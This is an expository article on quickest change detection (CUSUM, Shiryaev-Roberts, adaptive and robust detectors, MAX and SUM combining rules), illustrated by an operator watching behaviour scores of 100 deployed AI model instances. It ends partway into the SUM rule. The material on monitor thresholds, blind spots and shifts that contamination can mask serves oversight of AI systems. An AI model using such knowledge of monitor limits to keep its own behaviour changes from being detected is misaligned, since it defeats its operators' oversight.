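# Detecting a behaviour shift in a few models of a large deployed fleet by shrinking and summing local change statistics

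## The problem of watching many streams for one change

Sequential change detection, or quickest change detection, is the branch of statistics that deals with detecting a change in a process from measurements that arrive one at a time. It began in factory quality control in the 1920s and 1930s, when Walter Shewhart proposed raising an alarm when a measurement fell outside preset limits. In 1954 E. S. Page replaced the single measurement with a running sum of past ones, and mathematicians later proved that Page's rule is, in a precise sense, the best possible for one stream. Much of the recent work concerns many streams at once. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, survey methods for large sets of sensors, where one event may affect only some of them and nobody knows beforehand which.

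The operator of a large deployment of AI models has a similar problem. Suppose a fleet has 100 instances, each a deployed copy of a model that the operator watches separately, and each instance produces one score an hour. The score can be any summary of behaviour, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 in normal running. At some unknown hour, five instances begin to behave differently and the mean of each one's score rises to 1, while the other 95 stay the same.

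These numbers come from a simulation in *Scalable SUM-Shrinkage Schemes for Distributed Monitoring Large-Scale Data Streams* by Liu, Zhang and Mei (2015), who had sensor networks in mind and tried various numbers of affected streams, including five. Applying the numbers to models is an illustration that assumes scores are bell-shaped and independent across hours and instances, but real model scores may be neither.

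Even a shift of one standard deviation is hard to detect from a single hour's scores. In any given hour, about 15 of the 95 normal instances will score above 1 by chance, and two or three of the five changed ones will too. Any usable method therefore has to accumulate evidence over time.

### Why an hourly significance test fails

Rerunning a standard significance test every hour on the data so far, with an alarm whenever the p-value drops below 5%, gives an overall false-alarm rate above 5%, because the 5% applies to one test at a sample size fixed in advance. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes a clinical-trial scenario in which ten unadjusted looks at the accumulating data raised the false-positive rate from 5% to nearly 20%. McPherson's remedy was to tighten the threshold for each look, to 1.07% in that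 scenario, which brought the overall rate back to 5%.

That remedy requires a final look at the data, but a monitor keeps testing indefinitely. An hourly test reaches its tenth look within the first day and continues for months. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) states that, in most typical situations, someone who keeps collecting data until the p-value falls below the threshold will eventually reject a true hypothesis with probability one.

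Besides raising false alarms, the same test is slow to detect a shift. Suppose an instance runs normally for 1,000 hours and then shifts clearly. Fifty hours later, the average of all its scores is about 0.048, with a standard error of 0.031, which gives a z-value of roughly 1.5. That misses even the lax 5% threshold, because the thousand normal readings have diluted the fifty changed ones.

Shewhart's approach avoids the dilution by judging each reading alone, but it ignores earlier readings. To get one false alarm per 5,000 readings on average, the limit for a normal score has to be about 3.54. A changed score, centred on 1, exceeds that limit with probability 0.0055, so the expected wait is around 180 hours. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, call the neglect of earlier readings "information loss", but note that the Shewhart chart is the best rule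 for catching a change at the very moment it happens. For a shift that persists, a good rule has to determine from the data how far back to look.

### False alarms and delay

The scores from one instance form a stream $X_1, X_2, \ldots$. They follow a density $f_0$ before the change point $\nu$ and another density $f_1$ from $\nu$ onwards. A detection rule sets the alarm time $T$, and whether $T = n$ may depend only on the first $n$ scores. The alarm is false if $T < \nu$.

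The usual measure of false alarms is the average run length, or ARL, which is the expected time to an alarm when nothing ever changes:

$$\text{ARL}(T) = \mathbb{E}_\infty[T] \ge \gamma .$$

The subscript $\infty$ means that no change ever occurs, and $\gamma$ is the minimum ARL the operator requires. Liu and colleagues set $\gamma = 5000$, which is about seven months for hourly scores. The time to a false alarm is roughly exponential for most rules of this kind, so with an ARL of 5,000 hours there is still about an 18% chance of a false alarm within the first 1,000 hours.

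Detection delay is the time from the change to the alarm, and it is harder to boil down to one number, because it depends on when the change comes and on what the stream happened to look like just before. No rule has the smallest delay for every possible change point at once, as Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, point out, so one has to choose a criterion. The standard one is due to Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*. It takes the worst case twice, first over everything that could have happened before the change and then over the time of the change itself:

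$$\text{WADD}(T) = \sup_{\nu \ge 1}\; \text{ess sup}\; \mathbb{E}_\nu\big[(T-\nu+1)^+ \,\big|\, X_1, \ldots, X_{\nu-1}\big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_\nu$ is the expectation when the change comes at $\nu$. The plus sign turns negative values into zero, so an alarm before the change counts as a delay of zero. An alarm on the first changed reading counts as a delay of 1. The "ess sup" is the largest value that the conditional expectation can take, ignoring histories of probability zero.

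Xie and colleagues call this measure pessimistic because it assumes the least helpful readings possible before the change. Pollak's *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution* (1985) uses a milder measure, which averages over those readings and takes the worst case only over the change point. The choice hardly matters for the rules in this section. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2009) uses the fact that both measures reach their maximum when the change is present from the first reading, so a single calculation gives both.

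Lowering the alarm threshold shortens the detection delay but also lowers the ARL, because false alarms become more frequent. Delays are therefore comparable only between rules with the same ARL, and a short delay reported without an ARL does not show that a rule is good.

### The CUSUM

Page's rule starts from the log-likelihood ratio of a single reading,

$$\ell(x) = \log \frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)},$$

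which is positive when the reading is more probable under the changed density and negative when it is more probable under the normal one. For a shift from mean 0 to mean 1 with variance 1, the constants in the two bell curves cancel and leave

$$\ell(x) = \frac{x^2}{2} - \frac{(x-1)^2}{2} = x - 0.5 .$$

So each normal reading adds −0.5 on average, and each changed reading adds +0.5. The running total therefore drifts down until the change and up after it.

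If someone knew that the change, supposing there was one, came at time $k$, the evidence for it at time $n$ would be the sum of $\ell(X_k)$ up to $\ell(X_n)$. Nobody does know, so the CUSUM (short for cumulative sum) takes the value of $k$ that makes the sum largest, and it counts an empty sum as zero:

$$W_n = \max_{1 \le k \le n+1} \sum_{i=k}^{n} \ell(X_i).$$

Equivalently, $W_n$ is the height of the running total above its lowest point so far. Computing it does not require a search through the whole past. The best starting point at time $n$ is either the one that was best at time $n-1$, with one more term added, or a fresh start after the latest reading, which has the value zero. Hence

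$$W_n = \max\big(0,\; W_{n-1} + \ell(X_n)\big), \qquad W_0 = 0,$$

with an alarm as soon as $W_n$ reaches a threshold $b$. One stored number per stream is enough, however long the monitoring lasts.

Five readings show how it works:

| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading X | 0.2 | −0.4 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| X − 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.9 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| W | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

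The first two readings would take the sum below zero, so it stays at zero. Without that floor, the total after five hours would be 1.1, because the later readings would first have had to offset the −1.2 from the first two. The floor removes the dilution of the hourly test, because a thousand normal hours leave no deficit. The last hour at which $W$ was zero also estimates the change point, here hour 3.

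Three good readings in a row are not enough for an alarm, because 2.3 is well below the threshold needed for an ARL of 5,000. A threshold $b$ always gives an ARL of at least $e^b$, so $b = \log 5000 \approx 8.52$ is safe but higher than necessary. Moustakides and colleagues solved the exact equations numerically for this shift and found that a threshold of about 6.67 already gives an ARL of 5,000, although the general bound there is only 788.

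### How short the delay can be

The average gain per changed reading has a name. It is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of $f_1$ from $f_0$, or KL information:

$$I = \int f_1(x) \log \frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}\, dx .$$

For a shift of size $\delta$ in the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1 it equals $\delta^2/2$, which is 0.5 in the example. If the statistic has to climb to about $\log\gamma$ and gains $I$ per reading on average, the climb takes about

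$$\frac{\log \gamma}{I} = \frac{8.52}{0.5} \approx 17 \text{ hours}.$$

Lorden showed that this rough estimate is also a lower limit on the delay of every other rule when $\gamma$ is large. In one half of the proof, he builds a detector from ordinary tests by starting a new copy of a test at every reading and stopping when any copy raises an alarm. Each copy tests for a change that begins at that reading, and has probability at most $\alpha$ of ever raising an alarm if nothing changes. Lorden proved that the ARL of this detector is at least $1/\alpha$, while its expected delay is no longer than that of a single copy. With $\alpha = 1/\gamma$ and a likelihood-ratio test, the detector is exactly the CUSUM. The other half of the proof, which is harder, shows that no rule with the same ARL can have a worst-case delay below $\log\gamma / I$, up to a factor that tends to 1 as $\gamma$ grows.

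Fifteen years later, Moustakides (1986) showed in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* that $\gamma$ need not be large. For any $\gamma$, the CUSUM has the smallest possible worst-case delay in Lorden's sense if its threshold makes the ARL exactly $\gamma$.

Since the limit holds only to first order, it is worth setting it against exact figures. The delays below, in readings, are from Moustakides and colleagues for $\gamma = 5000$, beside the first-order formula:

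| Shift in the mean | KL information | log γ / I | CUSUM, worst-case delay | Shiryaev-Roberts, worst-case delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 17.0 | 13.45 | 14.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 68.1 | 43.13 | 46.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 1,703 | 482.88 | 557.87 |

The CUSUM's delay is below the supposed limit in every case, and for the smallest shift it is less than a third of the formula's figure. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns the ratio of the two as $\gamma$ goes to infinity. But the formula predicts the delay poorly at a realistic $\gamma$, especially for small shifts. It is better at predicting how much a stricter ARL adds to the delay. For the shift of size 1, doubling $\gamma$ from 5,000 to 10,000 should add $\log 2/0.5 \approx 1.39$ hours, and the exact delay goes from 13.45 to 14.83. So a fleet operator can halve the number of false alarms with less than an hour and a half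 of extra delay. But a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation takes about 20 days to detect in one stream with hourly scores.

The third row also shows how much the sampling rate matters. Delay is measured in readings, so an instance scored every minute would take about eight hours to produce 483 of them. This assumes that successive scores are still independent, which is less plausible the closer together they are.

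Besides independence over time, Moustakides' exact result requires that the designer know both $f_0$ and $f_1$, and that the stream jump from one to the other in a single step and stay there. The asymptotic version does not need independence. Bartroff and Tartakovsky cite 1998 work by Tze Leung Lai that extends its lower bound to dependent data, as long as the average log-likelihood ratio after the change converges to a positive constant and a further technical condition holds. For deployed models, the hardest requirement to meet is probably knowing $f_1$. An operator can estimate normal behaviour from months of logs but usually has to guess the size of a shift that has not yet happened, which calls for local detectors other than the plain CUSUM.

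The table's last column belongs to the CUSUM's main competitor, the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic. It adds up the likelihood ratios over all possible change points where the CUSUM keeps only the largest, and it too has a one-line recursion, which starts from zero and needs only the likelihood ratio of the latest reading, $e^{\ell(X_n)}$:

$$R_n = e^{\ell(X_n)}\,\big(R_{n-1} + 1\big).$$

The five readings above bring the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic to about 22.6, against a threshold of about 2,802 for $\gamma = 5000$. Its worst-case delay is longer than the CUSUM's, because the CUSUM is optimal by that measure. The Shiryaev–Roberts rule is optimal for a change that comes in the distant future, after many false alarms and restarts. In that setting its average delay for a shift of size 1 is 12.79 readings, compared with 12.94 for the CUSUM, so the choice between the two rules makes little difference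 for shifts of that size.

### From one stream to a hundred

The simplest way to extend this from one stream to 100 is to run a CUSUM on each instance, tuned to an ARL of 5,000 hours, and to act on any alarm. If the instances are independent, the fleet's first false alarm comes after about 50 hours on average, so the operator investigates a false alarm roughly every two days. Liu and colleagues note more generally that a well-controlled false alarm rate on each stream can still add up to a significant rate overall. The false alarm requirement therefore has to apply to the global alarm, which signals that something in the fleet has changed.

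Suppose the operator knew in advance which five instances would change. The log-likelihood ratios of independent streams add, so the five together supply $5 \times 0.5 = 2.5$ units of KL information an hour. Halme and Koivunen note that a CUSUM on the summed ratios is optimal in Lorden's sense. Its first-order delay is $8.52/2.5$, or about three and a half hours. The same formula gave 17 hours for one changed instance known in advance, so pooling the right streams can shorten the delay considerably.

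Pooling the wrong instances can prevent the operator from detecting a change. If the operator adds up the log-likelihood ratios of all 100 instances, as though the whole fleet were going to change together, the 95 normal ones contribute an average of −47.5 an hour and the five changed ones +2.5. The total keeps falling by an average of 45 an hour after the change, and the CUSUM built on it will stay at zero almost indefinitely.

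Averaging the raw scores across the fleet, as a dashboard might, detects the change, but slowly. If five of 100 instances shift by 1, the average shifts by 0.05, which is half its standard deviation of 0.1. This is equivalent to a shift of half a standard deviation in a single stream, so detection takes 43 hours (second row of the table), even with a CUSUM tuned to exactly that shift. Watching one affected instance would take less than a third of that time, but it would require knowing which instance to watch.

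One approach is to test every possible set of changed instances. There are about 75 million ways to choose five instances out of 100, and if the number of changed instances is also unknown, there are $2^{100}$ sets, or roughly $10^{30}$. Halme and Koivunen describe rules that run a separate CUSUM for every candidate set. These rules have very strong optimality properties, but computing them directly is infeasible, and shortcuts are a separate topic.

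The alternative is to base the decision on the 100 local statistics, one per instance. The computation grows only in proportion to $K$, the number of streams, and each instance has to report only one number an hour. Each CUSUM also finds its own starting point, so the changed instances need not all change at the same hour. This is useful in a real fleet, where an update may reach different servers at different times. The standard objection is that this approach discards information contained in the raw readings. Liu and colleagues disagree and attribute poor results to the way earlier methods combined the local statistics.

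Ten hours after the change, the CUSUMs of the five changed instances have climbed to around 5 each, with a lot of scatter. The other 95 are mostly near zero, though seldom all at once. The chance that a normal CUSUM is at or above a level $b$ in any given hour is at most $e^{-b}$, so on average up to nine or ten of the 95 may have reached 2.3, the value in the worked example, and perhaps one has reached 4.6. No instance is certain to have crossed the threshold of 6.67, which is too low for a fleet of 100 anyway. Most of the evidence is in a few moderately large values, surrounded by many small ones that mean almost nothing individually but can add up. The operator has to turn these $K$ numbers into one decision without knowing which streams will change, or how many.

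## Local detectors when the size of the shift is unknown

Each of the 100 local statistics has to respond to a change in its own stream before the operator combines them. The CUSUMs in the example respond well partly because they are designed for a shift of 1, which is also the true shift. In a real fleet, the shift will usually have a different size and perhaps the opposite sign.

### A CUSUM tuned to the wrong shift

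Suppose the operator tunes a CUSUM to a shift of size $\delta$, while the true shift is $\mu$. Each reading $X$ adds $\delta X - \delta^2/2$ to the statistic. After the change $X$ averages $\mu$, so the average gain per reading is

$$\delta\mu - \frac{\delta^2}{2} = \delta\left(\mu - \frac{\delta}{2}\right).$$

The gain is positive only if the true shift is more than half the assumed one. With $\delta = 1$ and $\mu = 0.4$ the gain is −0.1, so the statistic keeps drifting down after the change, though more slowly than in normal running, where the gain is −0.5. It can then reach the threshold only through a chance run of high readings.

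A standard approximation for the run length of a CUSUM gives the delays below, in readings, for an ARL of 5,000:

| True shift | Average gain when tuned to 1 | Delay when tuned to 1 | Delay when tuned to the true shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.3 | 580 | 183 |
| 0.4 | −0.1 | 111 | 63 |
| 0.6 | +0.1 | 39 | 32 |
| 1 | +0.5 | 14 | 14 |
| 2 | +1.5 | 5 | 4 |

Overestimating the shift delays detection more than underestimating it. A shift twice as large as assumed adds about one reading to the delay, while a shift a fifth as large takes three times as long to detect as it should. The problem is worse in a fleet, which needs higher thresholds, because the delay grows exponentially with the threshold when the drift is negative. For the shift of 0.4, raising the threshold from 6.67 to 10 lengthens the delay from 111 readings to about 305.

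Tuning every CUSUM to the smallest shift of interest delays the detection of larger shifts. A CUSUM tuned to a shift of 0.2 needs about 25 readings to detect a shift of 1, compared with 14 for one tuned to 1. One old remedy is to run several CUSUMs on each stream, each tuned to a different shift. Another is to estimate the shift from the data during monitoring.

### The Lorden-Pollak estimate

For streams where the size of the shift is unknown, Liu and colleagues use a method by Lorden and Pollak. The estimated change point is the last time a CUSUM-type statistic was zero, so the average of the readings after it is a natural estimate of the new mean.

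To detect an upward shift, each stream stores three numbers: the statistic $W$, the sum $S$ of the readings since the last zero, and their count $T$. When reading $X_n$ is due, the detector first updates $S$ and $T$. If the statistic stood at zero after the previous reading, it sets both back to zero. Otherwise it adds the previous reading to the sum and 1 to the count:

$$S_n = S_{n-1} + X_{n-1}, \qquad T_n = T_{n-1} + 1.$$

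From these it computes an estimate of the shifted mean,

$$\hat\mu_n = \max\left(\rho,\; \frac{s + S_n}{t + T_n}\right),$$

and only then does $X_n$ enter, through the usual CUSUM step with the estimate in place of the known shift:

$$W_n = \max\left(0,\; W_{n-1} + \hat\mu_n X_n - \tfrac{1}{2}\hat\mu_n^2\right).$$

The constants $s$ and $t$ steady the estimate while there are few readings to average. Liu and colleagues set $s = 1$ and $t = 4$, which is equivalent to starting with four imaginary readings that average 0.25. They also set $\rho$, the smallest shift that matters in practice, to 0.25.

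With these settings, the five readings from the earlier CUSUM example give:

| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading X | 0.2 | −0.4 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| S before the reading | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| T before the reading | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Estimated mean | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| W | 0.02 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 1.29 |

The low reading in hour 2 resets $W$ to zero and clears $S$ and $T$, so the estimate restarts in hour 3. After five hours the statistic is 1.29, against 2.3 for the CUSUM tuned to a shift of 1. It is lower because the size of the shift has to be estimated from the readings. If the true mean is now 1, the estimate will average about 0.79 after ten readings and 0.88 after twenty.

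If the detector used $X_n$ itself as the estimate $\hat\mu_n$, each step would add $X_n^2/2$, which is never negative, and the statistic would climb even in normal running. Computing $\hat\mu_n$ only from earlier readings avoids this and preserves the CUSUM's guarantee on false alarms. Xie, Moustakides and Xie (2022), in *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection*, give a short proof for a related detector, and the same argument applies here.

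Given the past, $\hat\mu_n$ is a fixed number, so $\exp(\hat\mu_n X_n - \hat\mu_n^2/2)$ is a likelihood ratio and averages 1 over normal readings. The Shiryaev-Roberts recursion combines these ratios into a statistic $R_n$ that grows by 1 per reading on average as long as nothing changes. Its expected value at the alarm therefore equals the expected time to the alarm. (E-detectors, a more general class of statistics, rely on the same property.) Whenever $W_n$ is above zero, $R_n$ is at least $e^{W_n}$, so a threshold $b$ on $W_n$ gives an ARL of at least $e^b$, just as for a known shift.

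A smaller $\rho$ lets the detector respond to smaller shifts but weakens the downward drift on normal streams. According to Liu and colleagues, Lorden and Pollak proved that the detector is asymptotically optimal for every true shift of at least $\rho$. For smaller shifts, the estimate settles at its floor, $\rho$, and the statistic drifts upward only if the true shift exceeds half of $\rho$. With $\rho = 0.25$, a shift under 0.125 therefore produces no upward drift. On a normal stream, the drift with the estimate at its floor averages $-\rho^2/2$, or −0.03 per reading, compared with −0.5 for the CUSUM tuned to 1. Normal statistics then stay above zero for longer, which matters when a hundred of them are summed.

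### Shifts in either direction

An operator often cannot say whether a score will rise or fall. Liu and colleagues run a second copy of the detector for downward shifts, with its own $S$, $T$ and $W$ and with the estimate

$$\hat\mu_n^{(2)} = \min\left(-\rho,\; \frac{-s + S_n^{(2)}}{t + T_n^{(2)}}\right).$$

The local statistic of the stream is the larger of the two:

$$W_n = \max\left(W_n^{(1)},\, W_n^{(2)}\right).$$

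That makes six stored numbers per stream, or 6,000 for a fleet of 1,000 instances, however long the monitoring lasts.

Monitoring a second direction doubles the opportunities for a false alarm. The argument with $R_n$ now guarantees an ARL of only at least $e^b/2$, so the threshold must rise by $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ to keep the same guarantee. For a shift of 1, this adds about 1.4 readings to the detection delay. Estimating the size adds more delay. In simulations with 100 streams, not knowing the size or direction of the shift delayed a combined alarm by roughly two to five more readings when at least five streams changed.

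### Estimating from a fixed window

The window-limited CUSUM of Xie and colleagues estimates the new parameter $\theta$ from the last $w$ readings before the current one, whether or not the statistic has returned to zero in the meantime:

$$W_n = \max\left(0,\; W_{n-1} + \log \frac{f(X_n;\, \hat\theta_{n-1})}{f_0(X_n)}\right).$$

Here $f(\cdot\,;\theta)$ is the changed density and $\hat\theta_{n-1}$ depends on $X_{n-w}, \ldots, X_{n-1}$. The parameter can be the mean of a normal distribution, a failure rate, a variance, or several such quantities together, so the method applies more widely than most earlier detectors of this type, but it has to store the last $w$ readings from each stream.

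The estimation error has a simple price. A wrong guess $\delta$ reduces the average gain from $\mu^2/2$ to $\mu^2/2 - (\mu-\delta)^2/2$, and the mean of $w$ readings has an average squared error of $1/w$. Once the window contains only changed readings, the gain is therefore

$$\frac{\mu^2}{2} - \frac{1}{2w}.$$

The gain is positive only if $w$ exceeds $1/\mu^2$, which is one reading for a shift of 1 and 16 readings for a shift of 0.25. With the usual maximum-likelihood estimate, each further unknown parameter reduces the gain by about another $1/(2w)$.

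A longer window reduces this loss but takes longer to fill with readings taken after the shift. In their worst-case analysis, Xie and colleagues count the whole window as waiting time, which makes the first-order delay $w$ plus the ratio of $\log\gamma$ to the gain. For $\gamma = 5000$ and a shift of 1, the best window is about 5 readings and the delay is about 26, compared with 17 from the same formula when the shift is known. For a shift of 0.25, the best window is about 80 readings. No single window suits both shifts, so Xie and colleagues also propose running several lengths in parallel. Halme and Koivunen used windows of 30 to 80 readings in their comparison.

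The older alternative, the window-limited generalised likelihood ratio, searches a window for both the change point and the new parameter at every step. All the evidence for a change must come from inside that window, so it has to be at least as long as the detection delay. The search needs a window of order $\log\gamma$, while the window-limited CUSUM needs one of order only $\sqrt{\log\gamma}$. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains that the CUSUM's window can be shorter because estimating a parameter takes fewer readings than proving a change.

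When scores are approximately normally distributed, the Lorden-Pollak version looks like the better choice for a fleet. It stores less, and its averaging period lengthens automatically as evidence builds up. The fixed window is useful mainly when the change is in something other than a mean.

### Outliers

All these detectors rely on the assumed density being accurate far into its tails. For a CUSUM tuned to a shift of 1, a single reading of 8 adds 7.5, which is more than the threshold of 6.67, so one logging fault or odd batch of prompts could set off an alarm. The Lorden-Pollak detector is less sensitive to an isolated outlier. Starting from zero, a reading of 8 raises $W$ only to 1.97, because its estimate of the shift is still 0.25, and an ordinary reading of 0 then lowers $W$ to 0.35. But two readings of 8 in a row raise it to 14.7.

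Zhang, Mei and Shi, in *Robust Change Detection for Large-Scale Data Streams*, change the likelihood instead. They replace $\log f(x)$ with its Box-Cox transformation, $(f(x)^\alpha - 1)/\alpha$. As the density approaches zero the logarithm goes to minus infinity, while the transformed version never falls below $-1/\alpha$. The resulting Lα-CUSUM is

$$W_n = \max\left(0,\; W_{n-1} + \frac{f_1(X_n)^\alpha - f_0(X_n)^\alpha}{\alpha}\right),$$

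which becomes the ordinary CUSUM as $\alpha$ tends to zero. For a shift from 0 to 1 they recommend $\alpha = 0.51$. No reading can then add more than about 0.51, a maximum it reaches near $X = 1.9$, and a reading of 8 adds practically nothing.

They measure robustness by a "false alarm breakdown point", the smallest share of arbitrary outliers that can make the logarithm of the true ARL negligible beside $\log\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the designed ARL. It is zero for the CUSUM with normal densities and 23.3% for the Lα-CUSUM with $\alpha = 0.51$. They also used the breakdown point to choose that $\alpha$. The CUSUM's weakness comes from the normal model, not from Page's recursion. With Laplace densities, whose tails are heavier, the log-likelihood ratio is already bounded and the best choice is $\alpha = 0$.

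The simulations used 100 streams, a shift of 1 and an ARL of 5,000. The main comparison summed the amount by which each local statistic exceeded a fixed level. On clean data with ten changed streams, the robust version took 9.2 readings to detect the change and the CUSUM version took 7.5. With one changed stream, the delays were 41.0 and 33.6 readings.

Zhang and colleagues then drew 10% of all readings from a normal distribution with standard deviation 3, kept the thresholds unchanged, and scored each version by dividing the logarithm of its actual ARL by its delay. With ten changed streams, the robust version scored 0.68 and the CUSUM version 0.43. With three, the scores were almost equal, at 0.34 and 0.32, and with one, the CUSUM version was ahead, with 0.27 against 0.17. A detector that has started to raise alarms too often can score too high, because frequent alarms also shorten the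 delay. Even so, the robust version has a clear advantage only when several streams change.

The Lα-CUSUM again requires an assumed shift size. Its formula also implies that the protection against outliers weakens its response to a large persistent shift, which looks like a long series of outliers. For a detector tuned to a shift of 1, the average gain per reading is 0.16 at a true shift of 1 and 0.34 at 2, but only 0.05 at 5 and nearly zero at 10. An operator using it would need a second, simpler check for large shifts.

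Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination*, study how fast any detector can be when a share $\varepsilon$ of the readings comes from arbitrary distributions. They limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, which is stricter than a bound on the ARL. They find that no detector can find some small shifts, however long it runs, because the contamination can mask them. If the operator knows only an upper bound on the standard deviation of the good readings, shifts up to about 0.07 times that bound are undetectable at 1% contamination, and up to about 0.22 times at 10%. These figures are for the worst case, where the bad readings are chosen to hide the change, and random faults may do less harm.

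For moderate shifts above that limit, the detection delay is proportional to $1/\mu^2$, as it is in clean normal data. For larger shifts, the tails of the distribution slow detection, and eventually a bigger shift no longer shortens the delay. Two or three extreme readings could be contamination, so any detector has to wait for more.

Tang and colleagues' detector nearly attains these limits, but for a large fleet it is at present less useful than the limits themselves. It compares medians or robust means of the earliest and latest readings, and it needs the contamination level and the heaviness of the tails as inputs. It also repeats the comparison for stretches of many different lengths at every step, so the computation it needs grows with the length of the monitoring.

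### The baseline

Every CUSUM-type detector in this section takes the normal density $f_0$ as known. Xie and colleagues remark that the error from estimating it is negligible given enough historical data. The amount needed depends on the ARL and on the smallest shift of interest, and can be uncomfortably large.

Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, studied a CUSUM for a shift of 1 with a target ARL of 100. When they estimated the mean and standard deviation from 50 normal readings, the true ARL had a more than 20% chance of being below 50. In a simpler version with only the mean unknown, the effect was still substantial at 1,000 readings.

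The mean of 50 baseline readings has a standard error of 0.14. If the estimated mean is too low by that amount, every later normal reading looks 0.14 too high, and the ARL drops from 5,000 to about 1,050 by the same approximation as before. If the estimate is too high by the same amount, the ARL rises to about 28,000. With 1,000 baseline readings, which is six weeks of hourly scores, an estimate one standard error too low still reduces the ARL to about 3,500.

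Lucky errors in the baseline lengthen the average run length (ARL) far more than unlucky ones shorten it, so the average over all possible baselines looks reassuring. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) points out that early false alarms can become more likely even as the ARL increases. Gandy and Kvaløy found that correcting the threshold to restore the average moves it in the wrong direction and produces more short ARLs. An operator has only one baseline, so the relevant ARL is the one for that baseline.

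To fix this, they resample the baseline data many times, re-estimate the parameters from each resample, and see how much the required threshold varies. Then they raise the threshold until the ARL reaches its target for 90% of baselines. In their simulations, this worked and lengthened the delay only slightly. Resampling the actual readings, without assuming a normal distribution, also gave good results for skewed data, particularly with 500 baseline readings.

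A short baseline causes less error when the monitoring period is also short, so a fleet monitor that runs for months does not get this benefit. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) studies short production runs, with a target of 30 for a truncated version of the ARL. With a baseline of 25 small samples, the achieved values were roughly between 24 and 31.

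Detectors for small shifts are the most vulnerable to baseline errors, because such an error looks like a small, permanent shift. With $\rho = 0.25$, an error of more than 0.125 in either direction makes the two-sided statistic drift upward once its estimate has settled at the floor. If each of 100 instances had its own baseline of 50 readings, about 38 would have an error that large, and their statistics would tend to climb although nothing had changed. Pooling the baselines of identical copies would reduce the standard error to 0.014, but then any instance whose normal score differs from the fleet's average, perhaps because it serves different users, would look changed from the first hour.

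## Alarming on the largest statistic or on the plain sum

The two simplest combining rules are to alarm on the largest of the 100 local statistics or on their sum. In the comparison below, every instance runs a CUSUM tuned to the true shift of 1, so any difference in delay comes from the combining rule.

### The MAX rule

Write $W_{k,n}$ for the local statistic of stream $k$ at time $n$. The MAX rule raises a global alarm as soon as any of these reaches a threshold $a$:

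$$T_{\max}(a) = \min\Big\{n \ge 1 : \max_{1\le k\le K} W_{k,n} \ge a\Big\}.$$

These are the same separate CUSUMs that gave a false alarm every two days, except that the threshold now has to suit the whole fleet. A single CUSUM raises a false alarm at most once per $e^a$ hours on average, and $K$ of them raise false alarms at most $K$ times as often. The ARL is therefore at least $e^a/K$, a bound that also appears in *Sequential Change Diagnosis Revisited and the Adaptive Matrix CuSum* (2022), and an ARL of $\gamma$ needs a threshold of at most

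$$a = \log(K\gamma) = \log 500{,}000 \approx 13.1 .$$

The Shiryaev-Roberts proof of the single-stream bound also works if we replace the single statistic with the sum of all $K$ statistics, which grows by $K$ an hour on average. It holds even if the instances' scores are correlated within an hour, as long as past scores do not help to predict the next ones. *Robustness of the N-CUSUM stopping rule in a Wiener disorder problem* (2014) derives a bound for continuous-time data that also holds for any covariance between streams.

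Liu and colleagues found by simulation that a threshold of 11.27 is enough. The general bound is too low even for a single CUSUM, giving an ARL of 788 when the actual ARL is 5,000, a factor of about 6.3. Subtracting $\log 6.3$ from 13.1 gives almost exactly the simulated threshold, so the difference does not come from the number of instances.

Going from one instance to 100 therefore raises the threshold by $\log 100 \approx 4.6$, so a changed instance's statistic takes about nine more hours to reach it. Going from 100 to 1,000 would add less than five hours to the delay.

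The rule is also easy to run, because each instance can compare its own statistic with a fixed threshold and report only when the statistic crosses it. Fellouris and Sokolov (2014), in *Second-Order Asymptotic Optimality in Multisensor Sequential Change Detection*, point out that each sensor then contacts the centre at most once. The alarm also shows which instance triggered it. If five instances change, detection takes about 14 hours, and the chance that a normal instance triggers the alarm first is about 0.3%.

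When exactly one stream changes, the MAX rule is close to optimal. Hadjiliadis, Zhang and Poor (2008), in *One shot schemes for decentralized quickest change detection*, prove that it asymptotically performs as well as a centre that sees all the raw data, even if streams change at different times. *Quickest detection in coupled systems* (2014) shows that, as $\gamma$ grows, its gap to the best possible rule stays below $\log K$, with delay measured in KL information. For 100 instances, this bound is the same nine hours.

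Both results take the worst case over all the individual change times, including the case where the other streams change too late to help, so they do not establish that the rule is fast when several streams change together. It is not fast in that case, because a single instance's statistic must still reach 11.27 on its own, and more changed instances only improve the odds that one does so early. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, the MAX rule took 8.7 hours even when the whole fleet had changed, against 2.0 hours for the plain sum.

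### The SUM rule

Mei (2010), in *Efficient scalable schemes for monitoring a large number of data streams*, proposed adding the local CUSUMs and raising an alarm when the total is large enough:

$$T_{\text{sum}}(a) = \min\Big\{n \ge 1 : \sum_{k=1}^{K} W_{k,n} \ge a\Big\}.$$

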